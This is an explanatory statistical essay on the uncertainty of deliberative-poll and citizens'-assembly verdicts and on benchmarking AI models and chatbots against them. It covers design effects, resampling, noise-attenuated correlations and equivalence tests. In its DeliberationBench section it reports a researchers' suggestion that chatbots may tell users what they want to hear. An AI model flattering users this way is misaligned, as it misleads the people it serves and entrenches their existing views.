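A panel can need more members when its task is not to answer a fixed list of questions. Brustle and colleagues also considered a panel that divides a budget among m projects. The panel has to grow roughly in proportion to m for its choice to be close to the best one for the whole population, because there are unlimited ways to divide the money and the panel may settle on one that happens to suit its own members. This result assumes that members are chosen by a uniform lottery and that the panel finds a nearly ideal division for them. A real assembly may meet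 neither assumption.

Adjustment is especially important when researchers look through many results for the most striking one. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether six chatbots differed in their effect on users' opinions, separately for each of 12 topics. They found a significant difference on one topic, US emissions targets (p = 0.01). Chance alone would produce a difference that large in one test out of a hundred, but in 12 independent tests the chance of at least one such result is about 11 percent. Hewitt and colleagues report that the difference was no longer significant after adjustment, so it is weak evidence that the chatbots differ even on that topic.

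### Whether an 80 percent threshold makes small panels safe

Redman defends small panels despite these wide margins. He points out that the usual calculation of the margin assumes an even split, whereas the mini-publics he works on require at least 80 percent support for a proposal. He argues that with so much support, a small sample's error is less likely to change the outcome.

Carson had already made this argument with numbers. If a recommendation has 80 percent support and the margin of error is 15 points, at least 65 percent of the public would probably reach a broadly similar conclusion, given the same opportunity to study the issue. A margin of 15 points requires only 43 people. For a 2016 jury on the nuclear fuel cycle in South Australia, newDemocracy wanted more certainty, so it used a 99 percent confidence level and a margin of 7 points, which required about 340 people.

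If 32 of 40 members of an ideal panel support a proposal, the Wilson interval for public support runs from about 65 to 90 percent. If the public were evenly split, a random panel of 40 would contain 32 or more supporters only about once in 11,000 draws. Even if self-selection had inflated support by 10 points, the lower end would still be above 50 percent.

But the threshold protects only against accepting a proposal that most people oppose. A proposal with 70 percent public support would reach the required 32 votes in just 11 percent of random panels of 40, and one with exactly 80 percent support would still fail about four times in ten. A proposal that gets 30 of the 40 votes fails, even though the Wilson interval for public support runs from 60 to 86 percent.

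Spada and Peixoto object that the rule affects which proposals an assembly makes. The need for near-consensus can discourage criticism and lead to shallow agreements close to the status quo. It may also put off members of minorities and people who doubt they have any influence. And because almost everyone has to agree, the assembly may drop radical proposals that most of the public would like, though Spada and Peixoto acknowledge that no evidence from assemblies shows this effect. All three problems are plausible, but they don't cast doubt on the majority support for a proposal that passes.

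They also warn against confusing an 80 percent threshold with a public that is 80 percent in favour. Nobody knows how much support an assembly's proposals will have before they are written, so organisers can't justify a small panel by assuming that opinion will be lopsided. This is a good argument about planning, but after the vote the interval can use the actual result, and 32 out of 40 is informative whatever the organisers expected.

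A serious objection to putting a confidence interval around a verdict is that the members' final votes depend on who else was on the panel. Suppose 22 of 40 members support a proposal at the start, and one persuasive member wins over ten more. The Wilson interval for the first vote runs from 40 to 69 percent, so the majority of the public may have been on either side. The formula gives 65 to 90 percent for the final vote, but it assumes 40 independent answers, and ten members changed their minds because of the same speaker. A panel without her might have stayed at 22, or moved the other way if its most persuasive member had been an opponent. The 80 percent threshold can't detect her influence, because the final count would be the same if each member had reached the same view alone. The correct interval must be wider by an amount that depends on the design effect, the factor by which such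 shared influences multiply the variance.

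## Allowing for the effect of group discussion

People who have discussed a question together tend to give more similar answers than people who have never met, so a panel provides less independent information than the same number of people interviewed separately. In a deliberative poll, an evaluator can estimate the size of this effect by comparing the small groups with one another. This isn't possible for a citizens' assembly that deliberates as one body, because there is only one group.

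### Why members of the same group answer alike

Organisers of deliberative polls usually assign participants to small groups at random. Before the discussion, two members of the same group are therefore no more likely to agree than two people from different groups. By the end, the members of each group have heard the same arguments, had the same moderator and influenced each other.

Suppose a poll asks whether AI agents should make payments for their users. In one discussion group, a man describes how an agent sent his mother's savings to a fraudster. In another, a woman explains that an agent pays the bills her illness makes her forget. Support will probably fall in the man's group and rise in the woman's, and each story can change the views of about ten people at once.

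In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) recorded who said what to whom in every small group at a nationally representative event. Well-justified arguments that one participant addressed directly to another consistently predicted changes of opinion, and such arguments reach only the members of the group where they are made.

### The design effect

The within-group correlation, r, measures how alike the answers of a group's members are. It is roughly the share of the total variance in answers that comes from differences between groups. When r is 0, members of the same group answer no more alike than people in different groups, and when r is 1, all members of a group give the same answer.

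If individual answers have variance σ², the average of m independent answers has variance σ² ÷ m. When the answers are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of members adds another rσ² ÷ m². The total is

(σ² ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The second factor is the design effect. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45. A panel of 500 is then only as accurate as 500 ÷ 1.45, or about 345, independent people. The table shows how quickly the loss grows for a panel of 500:

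| Within-group correlation | Design effect, groups of 10 | Effective sample size | Design effect, groups of 25 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 459 | 1.24 | 403 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 345 | 2.20 | 227 |
| 0.10 | 1.90 | 263 | 3.40 | 147 |
| 0.20 | 2.80 | 179 | 5.80 | 86 |

An evaluator can calculate the Wilson interval using the effective sample size instead of the actual sample size. If 300 of 500 people support a policy, a design effect of 1.45 widens the interval from 56–64 percent to about 55–65 percent.

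Group discussion widens the interval for the average change of opinion more than the interval for the average answer. In the earlier example, answers on a scale from 0 to 10 had a standard deviation of 3, and individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.9. If the final answers have a within-group correlation of 0.05, the variance between groups is 0.05 × 9, or 0.45. Under random assignment, the first answers contain no group influence to cancel this variance, so the changes also have a between-group variance of 0.45, out of a total variance of only 3.6. The within-group correlation for the changes is therefore 0.125, and the design effect for groups of 10 is about 2.1. With 523 participants, the margin for the average change grows from 0.16 to 0.24 points, while the margin for the average answer grows from 0.26 to 0.31.

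### Estimating the correlation

To estimate the design effect, an evaluator compares how much the group averages vary with how much they would vary if everyone had answered independently:

design effect ≈ variance of the group averages ÷ (variance of individual answers ÷ m)

r ≈ (design effect − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

If a panel of 50 groups of 10 people splits evenly on a question, individual answers have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. If the answers were independent, support would vary between groups with a standard deviation of 50 ÷ √10, or 15.8 points. If the actual standard deviation between groups is 19 points, the design effect is the ratio of the variances, about 361 ÷ 250, or 1.44, and the correlation within groups is 0.05.

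This estimate is rough even with 50 groups. Its 95 percent interval is about 1.0 to 2.2 for the design effect, or 0 to 0.14 for the correlation. With only 10 groups, the correlation could be as high as about 0.4. An evaluator with few groups should therefore try several plausible values of the correlation.

As a check, the same calculation on the first questionnaire should give a design effect close to 1, because participants had not yet talked to each other. A much higher figure suggests that the organisers did not assign people to groups at random, for example because friends sat together or groups formed by language.

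The evaluator can also test whether the discussion made groups diverge at all. To do this, the evaluator keeps each person's change of opinion the same but shuffles the group labels thousands of times. If the real group averages vary more than the averages in 95 percent of the shuffles, the variation is unlikely to be due to chance in who was put in which group.

### Resampling whole groups

An evaluator can also get an interval without estimating the correlation. If there are 50 groups, a computer picks a group at random 50 times from the full list, so some groups are picked more than once and others not at all. It calculates the verdict from everyone in the picked groups, then repeats the whole process perhaps 10,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

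The computer must draw groups rather than individuals, because drawing individuals would mix people from different rooms and treat ten answers shaped by one story as ten separate pieces of evidence. Resampling groups works for percentages, averages, changes and the gap between a model and the panel, but it tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few groups.

Some polls make this harder by moving people between groups. In a 2023 poll on generative AI that Stanford ran with Meta, 1,529 participants met in 792 small groups, and each person could attend up to four sessions. Someone who hears a good argument in one session can repeat it to different people in the next. The groups then overlap, so the evaluator has no separate units to resample. Some methods allow for overlapping memberships, but they require a record of who was in each group at each session.

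### What studies of small groups have found

The broadest evidence comes from 21 deliberative polls in which 5,736 people met in 372 small groups. Between them they discussed 139 issues, which gives 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. With all opinions converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the results were as follows:

| Possible effect of discussion | How often it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
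| Homogenisation: members' opinions become more alike | 59.5% | standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| Polarisation: the group moves towards the extreme it was already nearer to | 45.4% | moved 0.022 the other way |
| Domination: the group moves towards the initial view of its male, richer or better-educated members | 45–49% | between 0.015 away and 0.008 towards |

The discussions changed people's opinions without regularly pushing groups to extremes or towards the views of their most privileged members. The typical individual shifted by 0.2, and panel averages by 0.09.

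This is good evidence against some kinds of bias, but it doesn't show that the within-group correlation is small. If half of the groups move up by 0.1 and half move down by 0.1, the average movement is zero, but the groups differ widely and the design effect is large. The homogenisation figure doesn't show that the correlation is small either. Suppose the standard deviation of opinions within groups fell from 0.245 to 0.232. If the spread of opinions across the whole panel stayed the same, about a tenth of the variance now lies between groups, which is a correlation of 0.1. If the spread across the whole panel fell by the same amount, the correlation is zero.

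Experiments on group composition have the same limitation. J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences* summarises three American trials in which researchers randomly assigned 3,128 people to 330 groups. The other members' opinions affected a person's final view on only 4 of 34 questions. If the researchers used the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results. Group size and the moderator's style made no difference.

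At town meetings on the US federal budget in 2010, organisers in 19 places randomly assigned nearly 3,000 people to tables. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *Appendix to: When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather Than Polarization*, allowed for clustering by table and found that tablemates' initial views clearly mattered on two of six questions. The pattern was stronger when they combined four questions into one left–right score. People who sat with conservatives ended up more conservative than people who sat with liberals, and the estimate was 3.6 times its standard error. Single questions are noisy, which may be why the trials that J-PAL describes found so little.

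Both sets of results concern the opinions people held before the discussion. Two groups that start with identical opinions can still end with very different ones because one group has an unusually persuasive speaker, and the design effect also includes that difference.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, come closer to measuring the discussion itself. They had transcripts from a 2021 online poll of 617 participants, recruited with 38 American colleges and universities, who met in 116 groups. A language model rated each of 6,232 statements as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). When a group's statements were one point more supportive on average, its opinion rose by 1.6 points more on a scale from 0 to 10, after adjusting for its starting opinion and the topic.

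The members who said nothing on a topic, 28 percent of the group on average, moved by 1.2 points. Goyal and colleagues warn that the statements may not have caused these shifts, since people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then said so. Support is also hard to judge. Four human raters all agreed on only 37.5 percent of a sample of 40 statements. But the cause matters little for a confidence interval, because silent members moved in the same direction as the discussion around them, so their answers were not independent of it.

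The same paper introduces "opinion mixing", which describes whether discussion changes the order of participants from most to least in favour. It is based on whether the more favourable person in each pair of participants is still the more favourable one afterwards. In a 32-country poll on the metaverse in 2022, about 62% of pairs kept their order, compared with 65% in a control group that only answered the questionnaires. In the 2023 poll on generative AI, the figures were 66% and 69%.

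The difference was in the same direction on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, but it is small. More than 30 percent of pairs changed places without any deliberation, so much of the movement in a panel may come from people answering a question slightly differently the second time. The published intervals also understate the uncertainty that comes from which people took part, because Goyal and colleagues resampled the questions, which the same people had answered, rather than the groups.

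The discussions had a clearer effect on disagreement. The variance of opinions rose on 28 of the 71 questions among participants in 2022, but on only 2 in the control group. A model in which group discussion always brings people closer together would miss this increase.

An evaluator can't simply reuse a correlation from one of these studies for another panel, because even the moderator's opening instruction can matter. In *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014), 122 students in 12 groups discussed voting rights for foreigners in Geneva. Groups influenced their members most when moderators asked members not to take a position at the outset, and least when everyone had to state and justify one. With four groups for each format, the evidence is thin, but it is a good reason to estimate the correlation separately for each panel and question.

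### A whole assembly as one cluster

In a clustered trial, researchers give a treatment to whole schools or villages rather than to individuals. If they test a new reading method in only one school, they can't tell whether the pupils improved because of the method or because of an unusually good teacher, however many pupils the school has. Spada and Peixoto argue that an assembly has the same problem because it is a single cluster, whose members all hear the same speakers, read the same papers and live through the same events.

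The variance of an assembly's result then has two parts:

variance = variance between assemblies + (variance between members ÷ n)

More members reduce only the second part. Suppose that assemblies run in the same way would still differ by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, even with unlimited members. On an evenly split question, the margins of error are:

| Design | Usual margin (points) | Margin with differences between assemblies (points) |
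|---|---|---|
| One assembly of 100 | ±9.8 | ±13.9 |
| One assembly of 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±10.3 |
| Ten separate assemblies of 100 | ±3.1 | ±4.4 |

The 5-point figure is an assumption. A single assembly can't confirm or refute it, because measuring variation between assemblies requires more than one. Resampling the assembly's members doesn't help, since every resample contains people who heard the same speakers.

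Spada and Peixoto recommend recruiting one large representative sample, dividing it at random into several mini-publics and averaging their results. They know of no case of organisers doing this. Averaging is easiest when every mini-public answers the same questions. Mini-publics that write their own proposals may each produce a different list, with no obvious way to combine them. Averaging also does not remove any bias that all the mini-publics share.

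### Whether deliberative polls escape the problem

A deliberative poll with 50 small groups looks much like 50 mini-publics. Spada and Peixoto leave open whether using a simple process like this with a very large sample could avoid the problem. It would if separate polls had very similar results.

The small groups let an evaluator measure the influence of persuasive members and individual moderators, and using more groups averages these influences out. But the groups still share the briefing materials, the expert panels, the wording of the questions and that week's news, and members of different groups may talk over lunch. An error in the briefing can move all 50 groups in the same direction, and their close agreement would then make the verdict look more reliable than it is.

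A third term covers these shared influences:

variance = variance between polls + (variance between groups ÷ number of groups) + (variance within groups ÷ n)

With 500 people in groups of 10 and a within-group correlation of 0.05, the last two terms give a margin of 5.3 points. If results also vary between polls with a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin is 7.9 points. Having ten times as many people and groups would reduce it only to 6.1 points.

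Automated moderation can replace variation between rooms with a bias shared by all of them. The online platform that Goyal and colleagues studied uses an automated moderator, which manages a queue of speakers and limits each turn to 45 seconds. This removes variation caused by differences in human moderators' skill. But if the rules favour people who speak quickly, they do so in every room, so comparing rooms will not reveal the bias.

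Organisers could measure some of the shared influences by giving different parts of the panel different experts and separately written briefings. With two versions, they could see whether the choice of experts and briefings can matter, but they would need several to get a useful estimate of the variance.

This extra margin is unnecessary if the claim is only about what the public would think after reading this briefing and hearing these experts, because their influence is then part of what is being estimated. That narrower claim may be enough when researchers give a language model the same briefing and compare its answers with the panel's. A claim about the public's considered values in general does need the margin, since another balanced briefing might have led people to different conclusions.

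### Whether changed participants still represent the public

In 2011, the Japanese government was considering a pension system based on private investment. In a deliberative poll, support for it fell from 69 to 29 percent. Lafont objects that someone who agreed with the original 69 percent has no reason to accept the final result, because they took no part in the discussion and can't know whether it would have changed their mind.

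Lafont therefore thinks that giving mini-publics a share in political decisions would make the whole system less democratic. She says it would require "blind deference" from other citizens. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she distinguishes political, reflective and informational forms of this deference. She also criticises the idea that participants are "citizen-representatives", comparing it with the populist belief that a representative can embody the people.

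Fishkin replies that the verdict represents what the public would think if it considered the issue under good conditions. Most citizens also took no part in the ordinary polls that favoured private pensions. If a government is going to follow one of the two majorities, he sees no reason to prefer the uninformed one, just as nobody would convict a defendant on a vote the jury took before the trial. He also thinks the public need not defer blindly, because it can examine the participants' reasons. In Japan, for example, participants did not want to bear the investment risk of their own retirement.

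Lafont's argument is strongest where a panel's verdict binds people. It is weaker against a researcher who only measures how much a model differs from a panel, because nobody has to obey the verdict. It becomes stronger again if a developer trains a model on the verdicts and releases it to millions of people who took no part in the discussion and may disagree with the result.

Fishkin's reply holds only if other panels would have reached roughly the same conclusion. The Japanese result probably meets this condition, since 29 percent is 21 points below an even split, far more than the differences between polls assumed above. The British deliberative poll of 2010, in which support for a referendum on the European Union fell from 60 to 45 percent, is less likely to meet it. If the standard deviation between polls is 3 points, that variation alone gives a margin of error of 5.9 points, so a second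 British panel, however large, might have kept a majority for the referendum.

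## Comparing a model's answers with the panel's

Errors in a panel's verdict affect any score that measures a model against it. Chance in the draw limits how high even a perfect model can score, and self-selection can make a worse model score higher than a better one. The model's answers also vary from one run to the next.

### DeliberationBench

In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues compared chatbots with deliberative polls. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and assigned each person at random to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, chatted about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from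 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

The standard came from four deliberative polls on the same proposals:

| Poll | US participants | Subject | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 393 | How chatbots should behave | 36 |
| America in One Room, 2022 | 582 | Voting rules | 8 |
| America in One Room, 2021 | 962 | Climate and energy | 12 |
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | Taxes and benefits | 9 |

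These add up to 65 proposals, which matches the paper's text and the full list in its supplement. The paper's table adds up to only 63 and seems to leave out two questions, one on how human-like chatbots should be and one on using them in relationships with other people.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change among chatbot users with the average change in the poll. The two were positively related, both for the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no clear relationship in the control group (p = 0.46 and 0.26). This suggests that discussing the topic produced the relationship, but a direct test would compare the relationships in the two groups. The control group was a third as large as the other group, so its results were noisier.

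After the chatbot conversations, the standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 points on the America in One Room proposals and by 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents do. However, the rise in standard deviation was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so discussing the topic may not have caused it.

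All these results are about changes in users' views, not the models' own answers. The six models also date from 2025, and by autumn 2026 Jang and colleagues were testing GPT-6 models and Claude-Haiku-5.5.

### What the correlation leaves out

A correlation shows whether the proposals that gained most support in the polls also gained most among chatbot users. It doesn't measure the size of the changes. Suppose support for four proposals changed by −0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.6 points in a poll. A chatbot that changed users' support by a tenth of those amounts would have a perfect correlation with the poll. A chatbot that changed it by 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 points would too, although it raised support for every proposal, including the one that lost support in the poll. An evaluator should therefore also report the average gap between the two sets of changes.

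Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt do not name the test behind the two main p-values in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* or say whether the test allows for the polls' own sampling error. The published code should show both. If the test treats the polls' averages as exact, it shows only that the chatbots' effects resemble the changes among these particular 2,460 participants. The researchers acknowledge having to assume that another random sample would not have changed its mind in a dramatically different way.

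The number of independent comparisons also matters. The 29 America in One Room proposals cover only six topics, and people's views on proposals within a topic tend to change together. Someone whom the discussion persuades to support solar power will probably also become more favorable to wind. If all 29 proposals were independent, a correlation of 0.37 would be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If views on the proposals within each topic changed identically, there would be only six independent points, and the correlation would have to reach 0.81. The actual threshold is somewhere between these two values.

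### How noise lowers a correlation

Random error in either set of changes pulls the correlation towards zero. The reliability of a set of measured changes is the share of their variance, from one proposal to the next, that comes from real differences and not from noise. If the errors in the two sets are independent, then

expected correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the poll × reliability of the chatbot experiment)

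With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the square root of their product is about 0.55. A chatbot whose true effects perfectly matched the public's considered changes would therefore be expected to score only about 0.55.

A rough calculation shows the effect on DeliberationBench. About 256 people discussed each topic with a chatbot, about 43 with each of the six models. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and true average changes differ between proposals with a standard deviation of 0.2. The reliability of the measured average changes is then 0.82 for all six models together but only 0.43 for a single model. For a poll of 523 people with the within-group correlation assumed earlier, the reliability is 0.73. The expected correlation with the poll is therefore at most about 0.77 for the six models together and 0.56 for a single model.

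Hewitt and colleagues are therefore right that their correlations probably understate the true relationship, and independent noise can't easily explain a positive result. The noise is more of a problem when the correlation is low. Dale and colleagues treat a zero or negative correlation as the warning sign, and don't want developers to aim for a correlation of one. But noise from a small poll can bring the correlation close to zero even when the chatbot's influence is healthy.

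An evaluator can divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability to estimate what it would be without noise. An observed correlation of 0.35 would become 0.64. The uncertainty grows by the same factor, so an interval from 0.1 to 0.6 would become one from 0.18 to 1.09, even though a correlation can't exceed 1. The correction also doesn't account for self-selection.

### The highest score a model can reach

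Many evaluations simply count how often a model takes the same side as the panel's majority. Suppose a model knows the public's true majority on all 65 questions, and an evaluator compares it with an ideal panel of 150. The panel will sometimes have the wrong majority by chance, and the model then loses a point for being right:

| Public support | Questions | Chance that the panel has the right majority | Expected matches |
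|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 20 | 69% | 13.8 |
| 55% | 20 | 89% | 17.8 |
| 65% | 25 | almost 100% | 25.0 |
| All | 65 | | 56.6 |

The model agrees with the panel on about 87 percent of the questions. If chance errors were independent across questions, it would usually match the panel on between 52 and 61 of them. The same panel answers all the questions, so the true range is probably wider. With a design effect of 1.45 from group discussion, the expected agreement falls to about 85 percent.

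Two panels of 150 would agree with each other on only about 81 percent of the questions, because both would contain chance errors. A model that agrees with the first panel on 85 percent may therefore predict that panel's verdicts better than a second panel would.

A model that gave the population's majority answer on the 25 questions with clear majorities, and answered the other 40 at random, would score 69 percent. Giving the majority answer on those 40 as well would add 18 points, so the useful part of the scale runs from 69 to about 87 percent. A model with 80 percent agreement is therefore only about 7 points below the best possible score.

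Nobody knows the public's true percentages, and the panel's are a poor substitute because chance spreads them out more widely. On a question that splits the public exactly in half, a panel of 150 will typically be about 3 points away from 50 percent. An evaluator who treats the panel's percentages as the public's will think the public is less evenly divided than it is, and will set the highest score a model can reach too high.

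### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A matches the panel on 51 of the 65 questions and model B on 47. Both models answered the same questions, so the evaluator should look at where their results differ:

| | B matches | B does not match |
|---|---|---|
| A matches | 42 | 9 |
| A does not match | 5 | 9 |

The 42 questions that both models matched and the 9 that both missed don't help show which model is better. Of the other 14, A won nine and B won five. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would occur about 42 percent of the time (exact p = 0.42). The evaluator therefore has no good reason to rank A above B. A would need to win at least 12 of the 14 for the difference to be statistically significant.

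Comparing the models question by question removes some of the panel's noise. When the panel has the wrong majority on a question that both models answered alike, both scores change by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. With this paired comparison, the margin of error for the gap of 6 percentage points is about 11 points, compared with about 15 if the evaluator wrongly treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions.

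The panel's errors only partly cancel, because they still affect the result on the 14 questions where the models disagree, and public opinion on those is often closely divided. If 52 percent of the public supported the majority's side on all 14, and A matched the public every time, a panel of 150 would agree with A on only nine or ten of them on average. So a 9 to 5 split could come from two equally good models, or from one model being right on all 14 questions and the other wrong.

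A skewed panel is worse, because it consistently favours the model that shares its skew. Suppose two models disagree on ten proposed AI rules, each with 46 percent support among the public. People worried about AI are more likely to volunteer, which raises support in the pool to 54 percent. A panel of 150 would then show a majority for each rule about 84 percent of the time. The model that favours the rules would match the panel on about eight of the ten, although the other model matches the public majority on all of them.

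Neither the exact test nor a larger panel would reveal this bias. But an evaluator can check how much it might matter by shifting the panel's percentages by a plausible amount and counting the matches again. In some polls, the first questionnaire shows how the people who attended differed from those who stayed at home, and the evaluator can use those differences as a starting point for choosing the size of the shift. If a shift of 5 points reverses the ranking of the models, the comparison does not establish which one is closer to the public.

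### A procedure for scoring a model

To put an interval around a score, the evaluator can use the same kind of resampling as for a verdict, but vary every part of the comparison that chance could have changed:

1. Draw whole discussion groups, and keep all their members' answers to all questions, so that errors shared across questions stay together.
2. Draw topics in the same way, each with all its questions, if the claim is meant to extend beyond the topics in the poll.
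3. For each question, pick one of several separate runs of the model.
4. Calculate the score for every model, and the differences between models, from the same draw.

With only 12 topics, as in DeliberationBench, the resulting interval will tend to be too narrow. It also needs care when the score counts how often the model agrees with the panel's majority. If 77 of 150 people voted yes, the majority flips in more than a third of the redrawn panels, so a model with a high score will usually score lower against the redrawn panels than against the real one. Scores based on percentages or averages avoid most of this problem.

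An evaluator should also mark the close questions and give the score with and without them. In the example with 65 questions, removing the close ones would leave about 29, and a model that gave the public's answers would match the panel on more than 99 percent of those. But these are also the easiest questions, so a high score on them alone is less impressive.

Step 3 matters because models do not always give the same answer twice. Jang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. Asking again still changed between 5 and 30 percent of the simulated citizens' answers, depending on the model. Some of these changes cancel out when the answers are added up. When they ran the first questionnaire on the Korean reactors three times, GPT-6-luna's support for finishing them was 69.5, 73.9 and 73.1 percent. Claude-Haiku-5.5's stayed between 51.2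 and 51.6 percent.

Changes in wording had much larger effects. When Jang and colleagues replaced the names of the reactors with fictional ones and left out the date, GPT-6-luna's support fell from 69.5 to 43.2 percent. On a question about which climate technology to promote, 12 percent of GPT-6-sol's simulated citizens chose renewable energy over recycling technology when those were the only two options. With the longer list from the original questionnaire and the same scoring as for the human respondents, the figure was 94 percent, compared with 51 percent for the humans. An interval based only on repeated runs of one wording would not reflect these differences, so the runs should include several reasonable wordings and formats.

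### Testing for a match

Differences between a model's answers and people's are harder to detect with a small panel. Researchers often say that a model matches people when they find no significant difference, so they are more likely to report a match when the panel is small and its estimates are imprecise.

Before participants in the Korean poll received any information, 57.0 percent of those who took a side wanted to finish the reactors, compared with 51.4 percent of Claude-Haiku-5.5's simulated citizens. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −11.6 to +0.3 points. It includes zero, which would count as a "match", but it also includes a gap of more than 11 points. In another run, the model's figure was only 0.2 points lower, at 51.2 percent, but the interval ended at −0.2, which made the difference significant.

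An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the model's answers match the panel's. Before looking at the results, the evaluator decides the largest gap that would be unimportant, say 5 percentage points. They then claim a match only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90 percent because the method combines two tests, one for each limit, and each has a 5 percent risk of error.

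Claude-Haiku-5.5 would fail this test. Qwen-3.8-flash would also fail it after reading summaries of both sides' arguments. Its support at that stage was 61.4 percent, only 2.2 points from the panel's, but the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +7 points. The closeness was also partly luck, because the model's support had fallen sharply from 89 percent while the panel's had risen slightly.

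No model can be shown to pass a strict test against a small panel. When opinion is evenly split, the 90 percent interval for a panel of 150 extends 6.7 points either side of the panel's percentage, so even a model that matches the panel exactly can't be shown to lie within 5 points of the public.

Jang and colleagues used this approach to compare simulations in which six agents discussed a question together with simulations in which each agent saw only its own earlier statements. They set the limit at half an agent per group of six. For five of the six models, the 90 percent interval for the average difference in the final count lay within that limit. For GPT-6-sol, for example, the interval ran from −0.10 to +0.23 agents. So for these five models, the average final count was nearly the same whether or not the agents could read one another's arguments. Individual groups differed somewhat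 more than chance variation between runs would explain, but in both directions, so the differences mostly cancelled out.

The claim that chatbots influence people in similar ways needs such a test too. Hewitt and colleagues call the results for their six models "strikingly similar" because they found no significant difference that survived adjustment. With 43 people per model on each topic and the standard deviation of 1.5 assumed above, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 0.6 points on a single proposal. That is three times the typical change of 0.2 in the earlier calculation, so the study could easily have missed important differences between the models.

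### Why small panels inflate distances

Some researchers compare the whole distribution of answers instead of the majority or the average. A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the panel's share of answers for each option. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

Chance differences can only increase this distance from zero. A random panel will have slightly too many people choosing some options and slightly too few choosing others, and because the measure ignores signs, these errors add up instead of cancelling. The next table shows the average distance for a model that reproduces the public's distribution exactly, if every option is equally popular:

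| Panel size | Two options | Eleven options (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

With a panel of 40 and an 11-point scale, a perfect model therefore seems to get about a fifth of the answers wrong. This effect can also make a model look worse at representing minorities than it is. In a panel of 500, the perfect model's average distance would be 0.06 for the whole panel but 0.18 for a group of 50. An evaluator comparing these figures would wrongly conclude that the model represents the minority much less well.

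Jang and colleagues let the simulated citizens choose "undecided" as a third option and measured how far their answers were from the real panel's final answers. The distance was between 0.13 and 0.29, depending on the model. The right comparison is the 0.03 by which two samples from the same distribution would differ, so chance explains only a small part of the mismatch.

For a single percentage, the evaluator can remove the inflation by squaring the gap and subtracting the part that chance would produce. If the panel's share is p, the model's is q and the panel has n members, the corrected squared gap is

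(p − q)² − p(1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)

If 60 percent of a panel of 100 support a proposal and the model's figure is 55 percent, the squared gap minus the panel's sampling variance is 0.0025 − 0.0024, or almost zero. A five-point gap is about what chance alone would produce. On some questions the result will be negative. The evaluator should keep these negative values when averaging, because setting them to zero would inflate the average again. The formula assumes that panelists answer independently, so the evaluator should subtract more if the panel met in discussion groups.

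### How the 2026 studies of model discussions handle sample size

Several studies have also compared discussions between models with discussions between people. Researchers can run as many model discussions as they can afford, but this doesn't increase the number of human panels.

Jang and colleagues had each model play 498 respondents in 83 groups of six. They calculated intervals by redrawing these groups along with a human sample of 471. The resulting margins are about 6 points, and would still be about 4.5 with unlimited simulated citizens. They did not have participants' individual answers from the later questionnaires, so they could not keep the real discussion groups together when redrawing the human sample. The true margins are therefore probably somewhat wider. All six models still ended at least 10 points below the panel's final 59.2 percent, and the interval for each difference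 excluded zero.

The larger limitation is that the comparison uses only one poll and one question. During the three days of discussion, support for finishing the reactors went from 59.3 to 59.2 percent. A simulation in which nobody changed their mind would have reproduced that result almost perfectly. The study is good evidence that these models failed in this case, but showing that a model had succeeded would take many polls with different outcomes.

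In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) had groups of five agents consider the topics of 12 real citizens' assemblies, for which survey answers from 407 people were available. Flechtner ran each combination of 11 model set-ups, 12 topics and three conditions five times, for a total of 1,980 runs. In one condition, the agents only answered the survey twice. In the other two, they held a discussion, with either brief or detailed instructions on how to deliberate.

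The main outcome was the Deliberative Reason Index, which is based on how members rate statements about the issue and rank policy options. The index is high when pairs of members who hold more similar views on the issue also rank the policies more similarly. A group can therefore score high even if its members disagree. With detailed instructions, the index rose by 0.029 more than in the runs without discussion. It rose by 0.099 in the human assemblies.

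In Flechtner's 1,980 runs, results on the same topic had a correlation of about 0.11. With 165 runs per topic, this gives a design effect of 19 for the overall average, so the runs estimate that average about as precisely as 104 independent runs would. Flechtner therefore tested the effect by shuffling the conditions within each topic, and calculated intervals by resampling the topics. Each topic came from its own assembly, so resampling topics also captures differences between assemblies in the human data.

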